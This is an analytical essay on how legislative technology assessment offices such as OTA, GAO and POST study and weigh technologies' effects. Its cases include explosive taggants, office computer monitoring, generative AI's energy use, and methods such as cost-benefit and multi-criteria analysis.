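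Almost all explosives experts believed that bombers could evade the system, for instance by making their own explosives. Almost all police and terrorism experts believed that most bombers would not take the trouble. Both groups could have been right, since one was talking about what bombers could do and the other about what they would do. OTA agreed with the police, noting that hijackers had not smuggled weapons past airport screening even though ways of doing so existed, which was a reasonable analogy but not proof. OTA acknowledged that its judgements had not persuaded everyone and covered the remaining disagreements in a separate section.

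It then offered three options, stating that their order had no significance. Congress could require taggants and set up a procedure for deciding when they were ready. It could put off legislation while ATF continued development. Or it could drop taggants and encourage the executive branch to look for other ways of catching bombers. OTA still advised that it might be inappropriate to let the Treasury, ATF's parent department, decide when taggants were ready, since ATF had helped to develop them.

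Congress did not require taggants. It also stopped funding ATF's research, according to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), and The Spokesman-Review reports that it ordered the bureau to stop work on the technology. The decision came closest to the third option, but ending the research made it harder to settle the safety questions OTA had left open. The report's influence on the outcome is hard to judge because the manufacturers had opposed the bill before OTA began. Still, ATF's *Progress Report* records that members of a new study group on explosives, which ATF set up in 1996, went back to OTA's work.

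Switzerland began requiring identification taggants in 1980, so OTA's judgement can be partly checked against experience there. Between 1984 and 1994 the Swiss police solved 44 per cent of bombings in which they found taggants and 16 per cent of the others. The gap fits OTA's view that taggants help investigators, though cases in which a taggant is found may be easier to solve for other reasons. Swiss manufacturers found it too difficult to change the code with every batch, so after two years the government let each of them use a single code for all its products and change it every six months or after 150 tons. OTA's baseline programme assumed a new code every shift, and the Swiss experience suggests this would have been harder for manufacturers than OTA expected.

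### The 1993 self-study

OTA's director, John Gibbons, commissioned the self-study in September 1992, and the team finished it in May 1993. The managers of OTA's nine programmes each nominated reports they considered good policy analysis, and the team reviewed two from each. Two people read each report and rated it on a common form. Four former congressional aides from both parties also evaluated 12 reports by their own criteria. The team interviewed 13 current aides by telephone, commissioned essays from five former project directors and held a one-day workshop with ten outside experts.

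The sample probably made OTA's work look better than it was, because managers had chosen the reports for their quality and colleagues rated them. The criticisms therefore deserve more weight than the praise, although the outsiders were generally complimentary too, and several called OTA the best organisation of its kind.

#### Objectivity

The team found lapses of objectivity, mostly minor, in seven of the 18 reports by one count and in a third of them by another. One report was one-sided enough to look like outright advocacy. In others, the writers took a disputed assumption for granted or left out evidence, perhaps without noticing. Nobody accused OTA of consistently favouring Democrats or Republicans. The former aides saw lapses in five of their 12 reports.

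The team and the former aides reviewed the same ten reports, and each group found lapses in five. But they agreed on only four of the ten, two with lapses and two without. If each group had picked its five at random, they would have agreed on about five. This shows that careful readers could not reliably identify a biased report, even when they knew OTA well, though the lapses may still have been real. An office would do better to state its assumptions than to rely on a reviewer to certify that a text is objective.

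#### Readability

The average report was 254 pages long, and most congressional aides said they had time only for the summary. Aides drafting legislation used the rest for reference, so they needed to trace points in the summary to the evidence. The team rated ten of the 18 reports very good or excellent for ease of use. In some of the others, the main findings were almost impossible to locate. About half of the sample had no index, and a few reports took days to absorb.

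#### Analysis of options

OTA's weakest work was on policy options. On a scale of one to five, the reports averaged 3.8 for their account of the problem and 2.8 for their treatment of possible solutions. Eight of the 18 reports contained little or no analysis of what the options would cost or achieve, and only nine compared the options. Options took up about 15 per cent of the pages. Project directors most often said they had developed the options by brainstorming among the staff or by "sitting and thinking". Some had left the options until the last few weeks.

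Congressional aides disagreed about whether OTA should concentrate on problems or solutions, but almost all thought an option without analysis was useless. This is a serious criticism of an office that offered options instead of recommendations, because a committee that receives unexamined options must still find out which would work.

The team also compared 13 reports that started from a problem, such as how to improve cars' fuel economy, with five that started from a technology and examined what it might do. The technology-based reports scored lower on both their account of the issues and their options. The team suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to understand than future ones. Five reports are too few for a firm conclusion, but the finding matters because the early warning that Congress asked for in 1972 often requires studies that start from a technology.

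Its proposals included an editor to read every draft, a panel of senior staff to examine disputes about objectivity, more attention to the effects of options, and experiments with shorter studies. Congress closed the office about two years later, so the proposals had little time to make a difference.

### How long studies took

OTA's self-study put the usual time for a report at 18 to 24 months, but the reports in its sample took 26 months on average, with a range from six months to more than 36. The team warned that these figures were unreliable because OTA's records of when studies started were poor. Critics of OTA often give a more favourable figure, "18 months or more", which is a recollection by participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University, quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

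A committee that requested a study at the start of a two-year Congress could expect the report near the end, when its chair and many of its members were about to change. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that OTA's reports had too often arrived well after the decisions had been made, a delay that counted against the office when Congress closed it. Some late reports were still useful, though. The team knew of several laws that drew on OTA's work as much as five years after publication.

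Some delays occurred because OTA underestimated the work or did not have the right staff available, and others because committees asked too late. Speed also depended heavily on the project director. Experienced directors who already knew something about the subject led *Exploring the Moon and Mars*, which took about six months, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy*, which took about 15. Readers thought well of both. OTA could also save time by building on its earlier work. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, who had managed OTA's energy programme, recalled that a growing stock of broad assessments let the staff take on narrower and deeper studies later.

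OTA's defenders answer that Congress did not have to wait for the final report, because staff also gave testimony and briefings, wrote memoranda and background papers, and talked informally with committees. Mervis, in *OTA's Gibbons*, counted hundreds of briefings for federal officials a year alongside more than two dozen major reports. This is a fair answer to critics who judge OTA only by its publication dates, but the self-study gives reasons for caution. The congressional aides seldom mentioned these services, though the interviewers had not asked about them directly. Quick answers also fitted badly with the system of panels and reviews, and they delayed the main report. One team spent as much time on special requests, such as analyses of bills, as on its assessment.

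### GAO's handbook and POST's short briefings

GAO has written down much of what OTA left to its project directors. GAO staff reviewed a selection of OTA reports when preparing the agency's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). The handbook divides study design into three stages, and GAO expects teams to revise the design as they learn more. GAO also tells them to consider from the start what Congress wants to know, whom to consult and how to communicate the results.

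The handbook's procedure for policy options addresses the weakness that OTA's staff found in 1993. A team first works out what a policy is supposed to achieve and gathers evidence. It then identifies options and criteria for comparing them, analyses each option and presents the results. GAO's auditors routinely make recommendations, but its technology assessors can use this procedure to describe a range of actions without choosing one. This sequence should make it harder to add a list of options in the last few weeks, although teams under pressure may not follow it.

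A written procedure does not make a study quick. In its first trial assessment, on biometrics, GAO consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings arranged through the National Academies. Congress had asked for the results by June 2002, but GAO published them in November. GAO advises teams to allow enough time for writing, review and revision if they want to explain technical subjects clearly.

The UK's POST saves time mainly by attempting less. Its standard briefing, the POSTnote, has traditionally been about four pages long, so a legislator can read it on the way to a debate. The author reads the research, interviews specialists and drafts a summary of the evidence and the main disagreements. At a U.S. House hearing on Congress's own support agencies, the opening speaker said that members' needs vary, with some wanting a spoken briefing and others preferring a dense report.

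A briefing of this kind is too short for a full comparison of options, and its budget does not cover field tests or a panel that meets over many months, so it depends on research that others have already done. A four-page note on taggants could probably have met Ribicoff's August deadline, and it could have explained the technology and each side's case. But there would have been no time or money to test recovery from bombed cars or to estimate the cost of three versions of the programme. OTA tried to serve both kinds of reader by issuing a 31-page summary alongside the 269-page report, though it could not publish the summary until it had finished the analysis.

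## How effects on work and the environment are brought into an assessment

Assessors can often estimate what a technology costs but not how it affects work and the environment. OTA had a similar problem with taggants. It could estimate how much they would add to the price of explosives, but not how many bombings they would prevent. A firm knows what it paid for a new machine, but nobody may have recorded how the machine changed its operator's job or how much pollution was caused by making it. Before weighing such effects against cost, an assessor has to decide which of them matter and what evidence would show them. The 1972 Act gave OTA little help with this because it listed only broad kinds of effect.

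### The eight values of VDI 3780

The Association of German Engineers (VDI) drew up a more specific list in VDI 3780, its guideline on technology assessment, first published in 1991 and reissued in a new edition in 2000. VDI wrote the guideline for people who shape new technology, including engineers, scientists, planners and managers. According to its preface, reproduced in the technical standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the guideline offers shared terms and theoretical foundations but no ready-made instructions for a particular assessment.

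The contents page of VDI's *Technikbewertung* (2000) lists eight values relevant to technical decisions. The table gives some of the narrower aims under each value. These aims come from Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, a lightly edited teachers' version of VDI's definitions.

| Value | Some of the aims it includes |
|---|---|
| Functioning | Effectiveness, reliability, accuracy, long life, productivity |
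| Economy | Low costs, profit, the survival and growth of the company |
| Prosperity | Meeting needs, economic growth, full employment, fair distribution |
| Safety | Protecting life and limb, keeping risks low |
| Health | Physical and mental well-being, less strain at work and in private life |
| Environmental quality | Protecting landscapes and species, saving resources, reducing emissions and waste |
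| Personal development | Freedom of action, creativity, privacy, control over information about oneself |
| Quality of society | Participation, social contact, solidarity, transparency, justice |

VDI gives the environment its own heading but divides work among several. Job loss falls under prosperity, strain at work under health, surveillance by an employer under personal development, and employees' chance to take part in decisions under quality of society. An assessor who treats work only as a matter of prosperity will therefore count jobs without considering what they are like to do. VDI also separates economy, which concerns a company's own costs and profits, from the prosperity of society. The distinction is useful because a machine that replaces staff can raise profits while reducing employment.

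VDI distinguishes several relations between aims. Two aims compete if pursuing one makes the other harder to achieve. The relation is indifferent if people can pursue either aim without harming the other, and instrumental if one aim is a means to the other. Geldermann (2018), in *Integrierte Technikbewertung*, points out that the eight values can compete, so assessors cannot avoid trade-offs and have to set priorities for each problem.

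Economy competes with environmental quality when, for example, a factory saves money by leaving its exhaust gases unfiltered, and with health when an office saves money by making its staff work faster. Productivity, one of the aims under functioning, can compete with privacy. But values that compete in one case may support each other in another. A process that wastes less material, for instance, is more efficient and also saves resources. The assessor therefore has to work out how the values relate for each technology. Often some people gain while others lose, and VDI regards such conflicts of interest as normal in any society.

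An assessor also cannot finalize the list of effects at the start. According to VDI's definitions, every technology has consequences beyond its purpose, and discovering these consequences usually reveals aims that nobody had listed. A company that installs software to count its clerks' transactions may learn only from the clerks' complaints that it also needs them to trust their managers.

Lehrerfortbildung BW cautions teachers that naming the relevant values is only the first step, because VDI's octagon of values includes no rule for deciding which value has priority. German technical universities widely teach VDI's guideline, but it seems to have had little influence on the design of particular products, perhaps because VDI paid little attention to how engineers should apply it.

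### OTA's studies of factories and offices, 1984–1985

OTA faced similar conflicts of values in the 1980s, when computers were spreading through American workplaces. It started with factories in *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a study of employment, education and the workplace. OTA expected salaried and white-collar staff to make up a growing share of manufacturing jobs, so assessing automation's effects on industry required studying offices as well.

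Two committees responsible for labour, one in each chamber, asked OTA to study office automation when about 45 per cent of American workers worked in offices. The committees wanted to know how computers would affect productivity and the number of office jobs. They also asked which skills workers would need, what chances of promotion they would have and whether their working lives would get better or worse. OTA published the study as *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985).

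OTA gave the quality of working life as much space as economics. It held a separate workshop on the subject with epidemiologists, psychologists, union researchers and staff from companies such as AT&T and Honeywell. The chapter on the subject was the longest in the report, at about 46 pages, and slightly longer than the one on productivity and employment. OTA also carried out case studies and devoted chapters to clerical work at home, office work sent abroad, and the effects on women and minorities.

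OTA did not make a simple forecast of the number of office jobs, which it expected to depend largely on how two effects interacted. Computers reduce the labour needed for a given task, but they also make information cheaper, so customers and managers ask for more of it.

OTA found that employers had a good deal of choice in how the technology affected the quality of work. The mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s had probably encouraged firms to centralise control and organise clerical work like an assembly line. Newer networks gave employees access to shared data from their own desks, and some firms had used them to give one person or a small team a variety of tasks. Computer terminals could cause problems with eyesight, muscles and joints, but employers could reduce many of these with better equipment, training and breaks.

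The issues OTA raised for Congress included training, health and safety, and employers' growing use of temporary and part-time staff. It thought many other questions would depend on informed choices and cooperation by the people and organisations concerned.

### Computer monitoring at work, 1987

Employers could also use office computers to supervise the people who worked on them. A House committee and a House subcommittee on civil and constitutional rights asked OTA to examine this. OTA's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) dealt mainly with three practices. Computers recorded statistics such as keystrokes, completed transactions and the time each took. Supervisors listened in on employees' calls with customers, sometimes without either party knowing. Firms automatically recorded the time, length and destination of telephone calls, chiefly to control costs.

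#### Evidence

OTA collected evidence from several sources. One contractor reported on visits to 110 public and private offices. Another held workshops and gave questionnaires to 365 employees and 27 supervisors at six private workplaces, three of them unionized. A third interviewed 41 monitored workers at five sites. OTA's staff conducted interviews covering 35 workplaces and added questions to a survey of 45 large firms in the New York area. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, supplied 34 examples of how employees had reacted.

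Evidence of this kind is good for learning what people object to and why, but it is a weak basis for counting them. OTA's summary estimated that computer statistics helped determine the evaluations of around 6 million office workers, while its first chapter put the number at 4 to 6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) gave a figure of more than 7 million American workers and said that monitoring could turn an office into "an electronic sweatshop". OTA was more careful, and saw advantages for employers, who could plan staffing and spot bottlenecks, and for employees, who could get prompt feedback and more objective evaluation.

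#### Findings

OTA grouped the objections to computer monitoring under privacy, fairness and quality of work life. Monitoring seldom violated privacy in the strict legal sense, because supervisors had always been able to watch and count what people did at work. But it could take away the freedom to set one's own pace, which workers had kept under occasional supervision. Two clerks might do the same amount in a day, one working fast in the morning and the other steadily throughout. If the employer used minute-by-minute records to make both work at an even pace, both would lose some control over the job, even though they had done enough work.

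Opinions on fairness varied between workplaces. Some employees preferred a computer's count of their work to a supervisor's impression of it. Employees were most likely to resent the system where managers had imposed it without consulting anyone, set standards that seemed unreasonable or used the records to punish people. The same software could therefore have different effects in two offices, which limits what an assessor can learn from its technical description.

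Stress was the hardest effect to establish. Several studies had found more stress among monitored workers, but the researchers had not separated the effects of monitoring from those of workload, lighting, equipment and job design. Directory assistance operators, who looked up telephone numbers for callers, were a common example. A computer timed each call, but it also sent the next one as soon as the line was free. An operator might have felt strained because of the timing, the pace or both. A better study would have compared people doing the same work at the same pace with and without monitoring.

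The table sets out indicators of work quality that OTA's findings suggest, with a reason for caution about each.

| Aspect of work | What an assessor can look for | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether employees can vary their pace and choose their breaks | Daily output may look the same with or without this freedom |
| Monitoring | What the employer records about individuals, and who sees it | Managers may later use planning data to judge individuals |
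| Fairness | Whether employees understand the standards, can correct records and helped to design the system | Answers differ between workplaces with the same equipment |
| Stress | Illness, compensation claims and employees' own reports | Other features of the job may be the cause |
| Discontent | Staff turnover | Some employers can live with high turnover |

High staff turnover has long been a sign that a job may be unpleasant. At Ford it reached 380 per cent in 1913, as the company was replacing skilled mechanics with an assembly line. But OTA noted that employers might not mind losing people from routine jobs, since new staff cost less in pay rises and pensions. Employers may therefore have no reason to improve an unpleasant job, even when many people leave it.

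OTA also reported that employers in Norway, Sweden and West Germany generally used electronic monitoring to measure groups, and that monitoring individuals in Japan went against a tradition of teamwork. These cases show that firms could use computers without tracking each employee. OTA attributed the restraint in Europe mainly to laws on the quality of work life and to bargaining with unions. Data privacy laws did not seem to be a major factor.

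#### Options

Congress could leave monitoring to employers and employees, who knew their own workplaces, but OTA pointed out that most monitored workers had no union to bargain for them. Fewer than 20 per cent of office workers belonged to a union, and many contracts treated the choice of technology as a management right.

Alternatively, Congress could have the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health study whether monitoring caused harmful stress, and then consider regulation. Or it could fill gaps in the law, either with general rights at work or with narrow rules on particular practices. For example, it might let employers collect any performance data they wanted but require them to show employees the records and correct mistakes.

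OTA thought that health effects might offer the "most direct and least value-laden" basis for acting. This is politically attractive because members who disagree about dignity at work may still agree that employers should not make people ill. But relying on health effects alone would leave out much of what OTA had found. Even if research had shown that monitoring caused no stress, employees would still have had less control over their work, and Congress would still have had to decide whether that mattered. Considering only the effect that is easiest to measure can settle that question without discussion.

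### Indicators of environmental effect

Assessors of environmental effects have better tools. Geldermann, who writes about production and logistics, follows earlier researchers in sorting the tools by how intense an exposure is and how long it lasts. Analysts study accidents such as fires and poison leaks, which are brief, severe and usually local, by working through a production process and asking what could go wrong. For a product that may harm its users or the environment, they compare the concentration that people or nature are exposed to with the lowest concentration that has an effect. Damage that builds up slowly from many small releases calls for a life-cycle assessment, which adds up the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes, from the extraction of raw materials to final disposal.

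Life-cycle assessment has had an agreed international framework since 1996. Geldermann and her colleagues used it in a procedure they tried out on iron and steel production. The assessor first screens the techniques, then calculates the material and energy flowing through each, and turns the results into indicators. If one technique is clearly better at any of these stages, the assessor can stop there. Otherwise, the assessor formally compares the techniques using these indicators alongside technical and economic ones.

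Such studies are easier in industries that authorities already license. The European Commission has published more than 30 reference documents on the best available techniques in particular industries, which include limits on emissions to air, water and soil. Someone assessing steelmaking can therefore start with much official information.

Even good environmental indicators can miss some effects. Geldermann observes that people can measure pollution or the use of raw materials only within a limited area and period, while the damage may occur elsewhere or much later. The choice of what to include in a study can also change its result. For example, a study of a data centre that counts only its electricity use leaves out the mining of metals for its chips and the disposal of old equipment.

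Assessments of work have no equivalent of the life-cycle framework. Geldermann wrote in 2018 that researchers had not yet agreed on any method for judging the social sustainability of production. In an assessment that covers both work and the environment, a committee may therefore take a standardised figure for carbon emissions more seriously than 41 interviews about stress, even if the interviews concern a larger effect.

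### GAO's assessment of generative AI, 2025

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers both kinds of effect for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. STAA, GAO's science and technology team, carried out the assessment for members of Congress and examined environmental effects, effects on people, and options for policymakers. The project ran from November 2023 to April 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in EPTA's list of projects. It took about 17 months, nearly as long as a typical OTA study.

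#### Energy and water

GAO reported that generative AI uses a great deal of electricity and water but could not say how much, because companies generally do not report the details. Most existing estimates cover the energy used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions, but a model also uses electricity each time it answers a question. GAO found few estimates of water use.

The best official figures were for data centres as a whole. GAO quoted the International Energy Agency (IEA), which estimated that data centres accounted for about 4 per cent of US electricity demand in 2022 and could reach 6 per cent in 2026. GAO could not tell how much of this was due to generative AI, because data centres also store files, run websites and process payments.

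The IEA's newer figures cover the whole world, so they are not directly comparable. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The IEA projected in 2026 that the total would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It attributed about three quarters of the increase, nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year, to AI facilities.

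This partly answers the question GAO had left open, but only for future growth and for AI as a whole. The projection is also uncertain. The IEA expects shortages of chip components and power equipment, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid, to limit growth. It does not expect companies to build everything they have planned. Local effects may be more pressing for a legislature than the world total. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support.

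#### Effects on people

GAO highlighted five risks to people, society and culture. One is that unsafe systems may give inaccurate information, produce undesirable content or help someone with malicious aims. GAO did not rank the risks by size. It said definitive statements were difficult to make because the technology was changing fast and private developers did not disclose some key technical information.

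These two obstacles need different remedies. If developers disclosed more, GAO could describe current models better, but its description would still go out of date. An assessor can deal with rapid change only by repeating the work or by concentrating on effects that do not depend on the details of a particular model.

#### Options

GAO set out three policy options for environmental effects and three for effects on people. One option in each group was to continue current efforts. The other two environmental options were to encourage companies to report more data, including the effects of making and disposing of equipment, and to encourage more efficient models and hardware. The other two options for effects on people were to promote existing frameworks for managing AI risks, such as GAO's own and that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to help industry share good practice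 and set standards.

GAO listed drawbacks for each option, as its handbook advises. Companies may regard the data as proprietary. Independent reviews under the frameworks may be expensive, slow or insufficient, and agreeing on standards takes time. GAO also warned that generative AI's energy use could become hard to separate from that of other software as companies build it into ordinary products. Better disclosure may therefore be less useful the later it comes.

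GAO's options were rather cautious given its findings. It had found that companies were withholding information it needed, yet none of the examples it gave would require them to release it. Mandatory reporting would have had drawbacks, such as the cost to small firms and the exposure of trade secrets, but including it alongside the voluntary measures would have given Congress a fuller range of choices.

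In February 2024, while GAO was at work, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced a bill to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for measuring and reporting AI's environmental impacts. Developers would have reported voluntarily. Common standards would help even if reporting were not required, because figures from two companies are of little use if one counts only training and the other includes everyday use. Markey welcomed GAO's findings in his office's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts*.

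#### Work quality

GAO mainly considered how many jobs would disappear and which tasks would change. It noted that generative AI may displace workers and could greatly increase productivity, but none of its six options specifically addresses working conditions. OTA, by contrast, had examined whether working lives would get better or worse in its office study, and who controlled the pace of work and who could see the records in its monitoring study.

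Those questions also apply to an employee whose work an AI system assigns, times or grades. An assessor could ask whether the employee knows what the system records, can challenge its judgement and had any say in how the employer introduced it. Much of the evidence would be easier to get than figures for a model's energy use. OTA learned about monitoring by visiting offices and talking to people there, without needing the software's source code. A similar study of AI would need the cooperation of employers, unions and employees, but it could begin without confidential data from the models' developers.

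## How non-economic effects are weighed against cost

Even with good evidence about working conditions or pollution, a committee still has to decide how much to spend on improving them. An assessor can convert these effects into money, score them using explicit weights, describe them and leave the weighing to legislators, or put the question to a panel of citizens. Each method requires someone to judge how much one thing matters compared with another, and the methods differ mainly in who makes that judgement and whether readers can see it.

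### Cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analyst lists a proposal's effects, estimates their size and puts a money value on each. The analyst reduces the value of future effects by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Subtracting the costs from the benefits gives the net benefit, and dividing the benefits by the costs gives the benefit-cost ratio. Because all the effects are measured in money, a committee can compare different kinds of project, such as a flood barrier and a railway.

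Cost-benefit analysis is weakest where the analyst has to price things that nobody buys or sells, such as control over one's pace of work. The analyst can ask people how much they would pay to keep that control, or find out how much extra employers have to pay for jobs without it. But people with little money can't offer as much, and people with few other job offers will accept less extra pay, so the same loss can look smaller when it falls on them.

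Suppose monitoring software would save a company $1 million a year but take away 1,000 clerks' control over their pace of work. If an analyst values each clerk's loss at $500 a year, the software has a net benefit of $500,000 a year, but at $1,500 it has a net cost of $500,000. An analyst who trusts neither figure may leave the loss out of the calculation, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

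HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, also requires officials to consider costs and benefits that they cannot express in money, who gains and who loses, and how uncertain the results are. Even so, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, decision-makers have continued to overemphasise benefit-cost ratios. The ministry promised to make clear that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. New guidance may not change the habit, since a single number is easier to remember and quote than a discussion of fairness.

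### Multi-criteria analysis

Multi-criteria analysis can compare options without putting a price on their effects. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* sets out the usual steps. Experts and interested parties first agree on the criteria. They score each option on each criterion, usually from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, and meet to discuss the scores they disagree on. They then give each criterion a weight, calculate a total for every option and test whether the ranking changes under other reasonable scores or weights.

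The total for an option is

V = Σ (w × s)

where s is the option's score on a criterion, w is the weight of that criterion, and Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for all the criteria. The weights themselves add up to 1.

In this invented example, a committee is considering what conditions to put on companies that bring AI into office work. Option A sets no conditions. Option B requires companies to disclose what their systems record and how much energy they use, and to consult their employees. Option C sets binding limits on monitoring and energy use. All scores are out of 100, and a high score for cost means the option is cheap.

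| Option | Low cost | Work quality | Environment | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no conditions | 100 | 20 | 10 | **66** | 49 | 32 |
| B: disclosure and consultation | 70 | 60 | 50 | 64 | **61** | 58 |
| C: binding limits | 20 | 80 | 90 | 46 | 59 | **72** |

With the first set of weights, for example, B's total is 0.6 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 64. Each option has the highest total under one set of weights, even though the scores are the same. Three committee members could therefore agree on every fact and still vote for different options.

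If work quality and the environment have equal weights, members only need to agree on which of three ranges the weight for cost falls in. A ranks first above about 0.57, B between 0.375 and about 0.57, and C below 0.375. Members who would set the weight at 0.4 and at 0.55 don't need to settle their difference, because both should choose B.

A ranking can be much more fragile than this. In an example from the UK guide, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 per cent, and lowering two others by five percentage points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5.

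Assessors who weight all effects equally are still making a judgement about how much each one matters. In *Modeling Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Relational Terms*, Van Est, Ganzevles and Nentwich compared how far parliament, government, science and society shape twelve European assessment offices. They looked at nine features of each office, including its funding, board and procedures for reviewing drafts, and counted all nine equally. Someone who thinks funding an office gives more power over it than reviewing its drafts would weight those features differently and get different results.

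The choice of criteria can also distort the result. If a committee uses both stress and staff turnover as criteria, and people leave because of stress, it counts some of the harm twice. The UK guide therefore tells analysts to look for criteria whose scores depend on one another.

### Why a weight depends on its scale

In swing weighting, the weight given to a criterion must reflect how much the difference between the best and worst options on that criterion matters. The UK guide forbids choosing weights by how important each criterion is in general, and gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to the family, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight in choosing between them.

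Suppose that in the invented example option A costs companies nothing, B costs them $30 million a year and C costs them $80 million, and that each point on the cost scale stands for $1 million. If an analyst stretches the scale so that a score of zero stands for $400 million instead of $100 million, the cost scores become 100, 92.5 and 80. With the same weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the totals are 66 for A, 77.5 for B and 82 for C. C moves from last place to first, although the options and weights are the same. Readers therefore can't interpret a cost weight of 0.6 unless they know what 100 points of cost represent.

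Money values act as weights in the same way. On the original scale, with weights of 0.6 for cost and 0.2 for work quality, a point of work quality is worth a third of a point of cost, or about $333,000. A cost-benefit analyst who priced each point of work quality and environment at that amount would also rank A first. The other two sets of weights imply prices of $750,000 a point, at which B would rank first, and $2 million a point, at which C would. A committee that rejects multi-criteria analysis because the weights are subjective should therefore also check how the prices in its cost-benefit analysis were chosen.

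Keeping cost out of the total can make the trade-off clearer. Analysts following the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, another UK government guide, weight only the benefits and then compare the total with cost. With work quality and the environment weighted equally, A has 15 points, B has 55 and C has 85. The committee can then ask whether B's 40 extra points over A are worth $30 million a year, and whether C's 30 extra points over B are worth a further $50 million.

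The UK government lets officials use multi-criteria analysis to narrow down a long list of options, but requires them to compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. An effect that nobody can put a monetary value on may therefore help an option reach the shortlist but count for little in the final choice.

### Multi-criteria mapping

In multi-criteria mapping, a method developed at the University of Sussex, analysts record how the ranking of options changes from one participant to another. With other methods, they often try to get a group to agree on one set of weights. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Stirling and Coburn, 2014) describes an interview of about two to three hours. Every participant in a project appraises the same core set of options and can add others. Participants also choose their own criteria, so an employer and a trade unionist can judge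 the options by different lists.

The participant then gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on every criterion and explains both. In the invented example, a trade unionist might score B at 40 for work quality if consultation is a formality and at 80 if it is genuine. With the first set of weights, B's total would then be between 60 and 68. A's total is 66, so the better option would depend on how employers behaved. Finally, the participant assigns weights, sees the resulting ranking and can adjust the weights until the ranking reflects his or her view.

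The analyst reports the rankings separately and tries to explain why they differ, because averaging the weights would hide the disagreement. If the three sets of weights in the table belonged to three people, their average would be the middle set, and B would win. A reader might conclude that the group favoured B, when only one of the three had ranked it first. The separate rankings also show that B never comes last, which a committee looking for a compromise would want to know.

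Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, found that regulators' existing procedures neglected many possible effects, and tried multicriteria mapping on a genetically modified crop. Researchers later used the method in a larger project on obesity, described in the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*. Between 2003 and 2006, 27 researchers in nine countries interviewed more than 180 people about 12 strategies, from food labelling to transport planning.

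Participants can manipulate the results by choosing scores that put their favourite option first. Stirling and Coburn advise interviewers to allow this, ask for reasons, and record any suspicions afterwards. The method is therefore better at showing what people believe than whether they are right. A legislature would still need an assessor to check the claims behind the scores, and its members would still have to vote.

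### Options tables

OTA and GAO have usually listed policy options with their advantages and drawbacks and left the weighing to Congress. In the invented example, an options table would give each option's cost and describe its effects on employees and the environment, without weights or totals. Elected members would then decide what mattered most and answer to voters for the decision.

This avoids false precision, and members who disagree about values can all use the same table. But it works only if the assessor has analysed the options well enough for readers to compare them, which OTA often had not done. Members particularly need to know who would gain and lose from each option. OTA's 1993 self-study rated how well the 18 reports it reviewed analysed the positions of affected groups when describing the problem. It rated five as very good or excellent and six as fair or poor. Only eight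 reports discussed which groups would support the options or how the options would affect them.

An options table can also weight effects implicitly, by leaving some out. If it has no column for work quality, a legislator who relies on it will give work quality no weight without having decided to. For example, nothing in GAO's six options on generative AI prompted a committee to weigh working conditions against cost.

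### Sclove's criticism of OTA's objectivity

Richard Sclove, an American advocate of citizen participation, argued in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that all of OTA's work contained hidden value judgements. He believed that no assessment could avoid using values, but he criticised OTA for not saying which ones it used. Its analysts routinely judged technologies by their effects on efficiency, productivity, economic growth, health and national security. Sclove argued that people in Washington shared these aims so widely that the analysts no longer recognised them as values, and gave less attention to other defensible aims.

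Sclove also doubted that a panel of experts who disagreed could represent the public. Experts tend to be well educated and well paid, and they often share an interest in more research funding and less government interference in research. Adding organised groups helps, but he thought it still leaves gaps. He imagined a panel assessing private cars, home air conditioning and suburbs without pavements. The consumer group would ask about prices, the union about jobs and the environmental group about pollution, but nobody would ask whether these things would make neighbours stop talking to each other.

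Some former OTA staff rejected the charge that they had ignored the public. The Congressional Research Service quotes one who called the charge "outrageous" and said that OTA's process was "nothing if not participatory". OTA's advisory panels, such as the one on taggants, involved affected groups throughout its studies. Fred Wood, another former staff member, described such participation as a bedrock principle but admitted that it could take a lot of time and still fall short of full balance.

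The staff's reply shows that OTA consulted people other than experts. But it does not answer Sclove's main point, because organised groups can take part throughout a study even if its authors never state their own assumptions. OTA's report on computer monitoring partly supports each side. Its attention to privacy and fairness is hard to reconcile with a general neglect of social values, but treating health effects as the least value-laden basis for a law was a value judgement.

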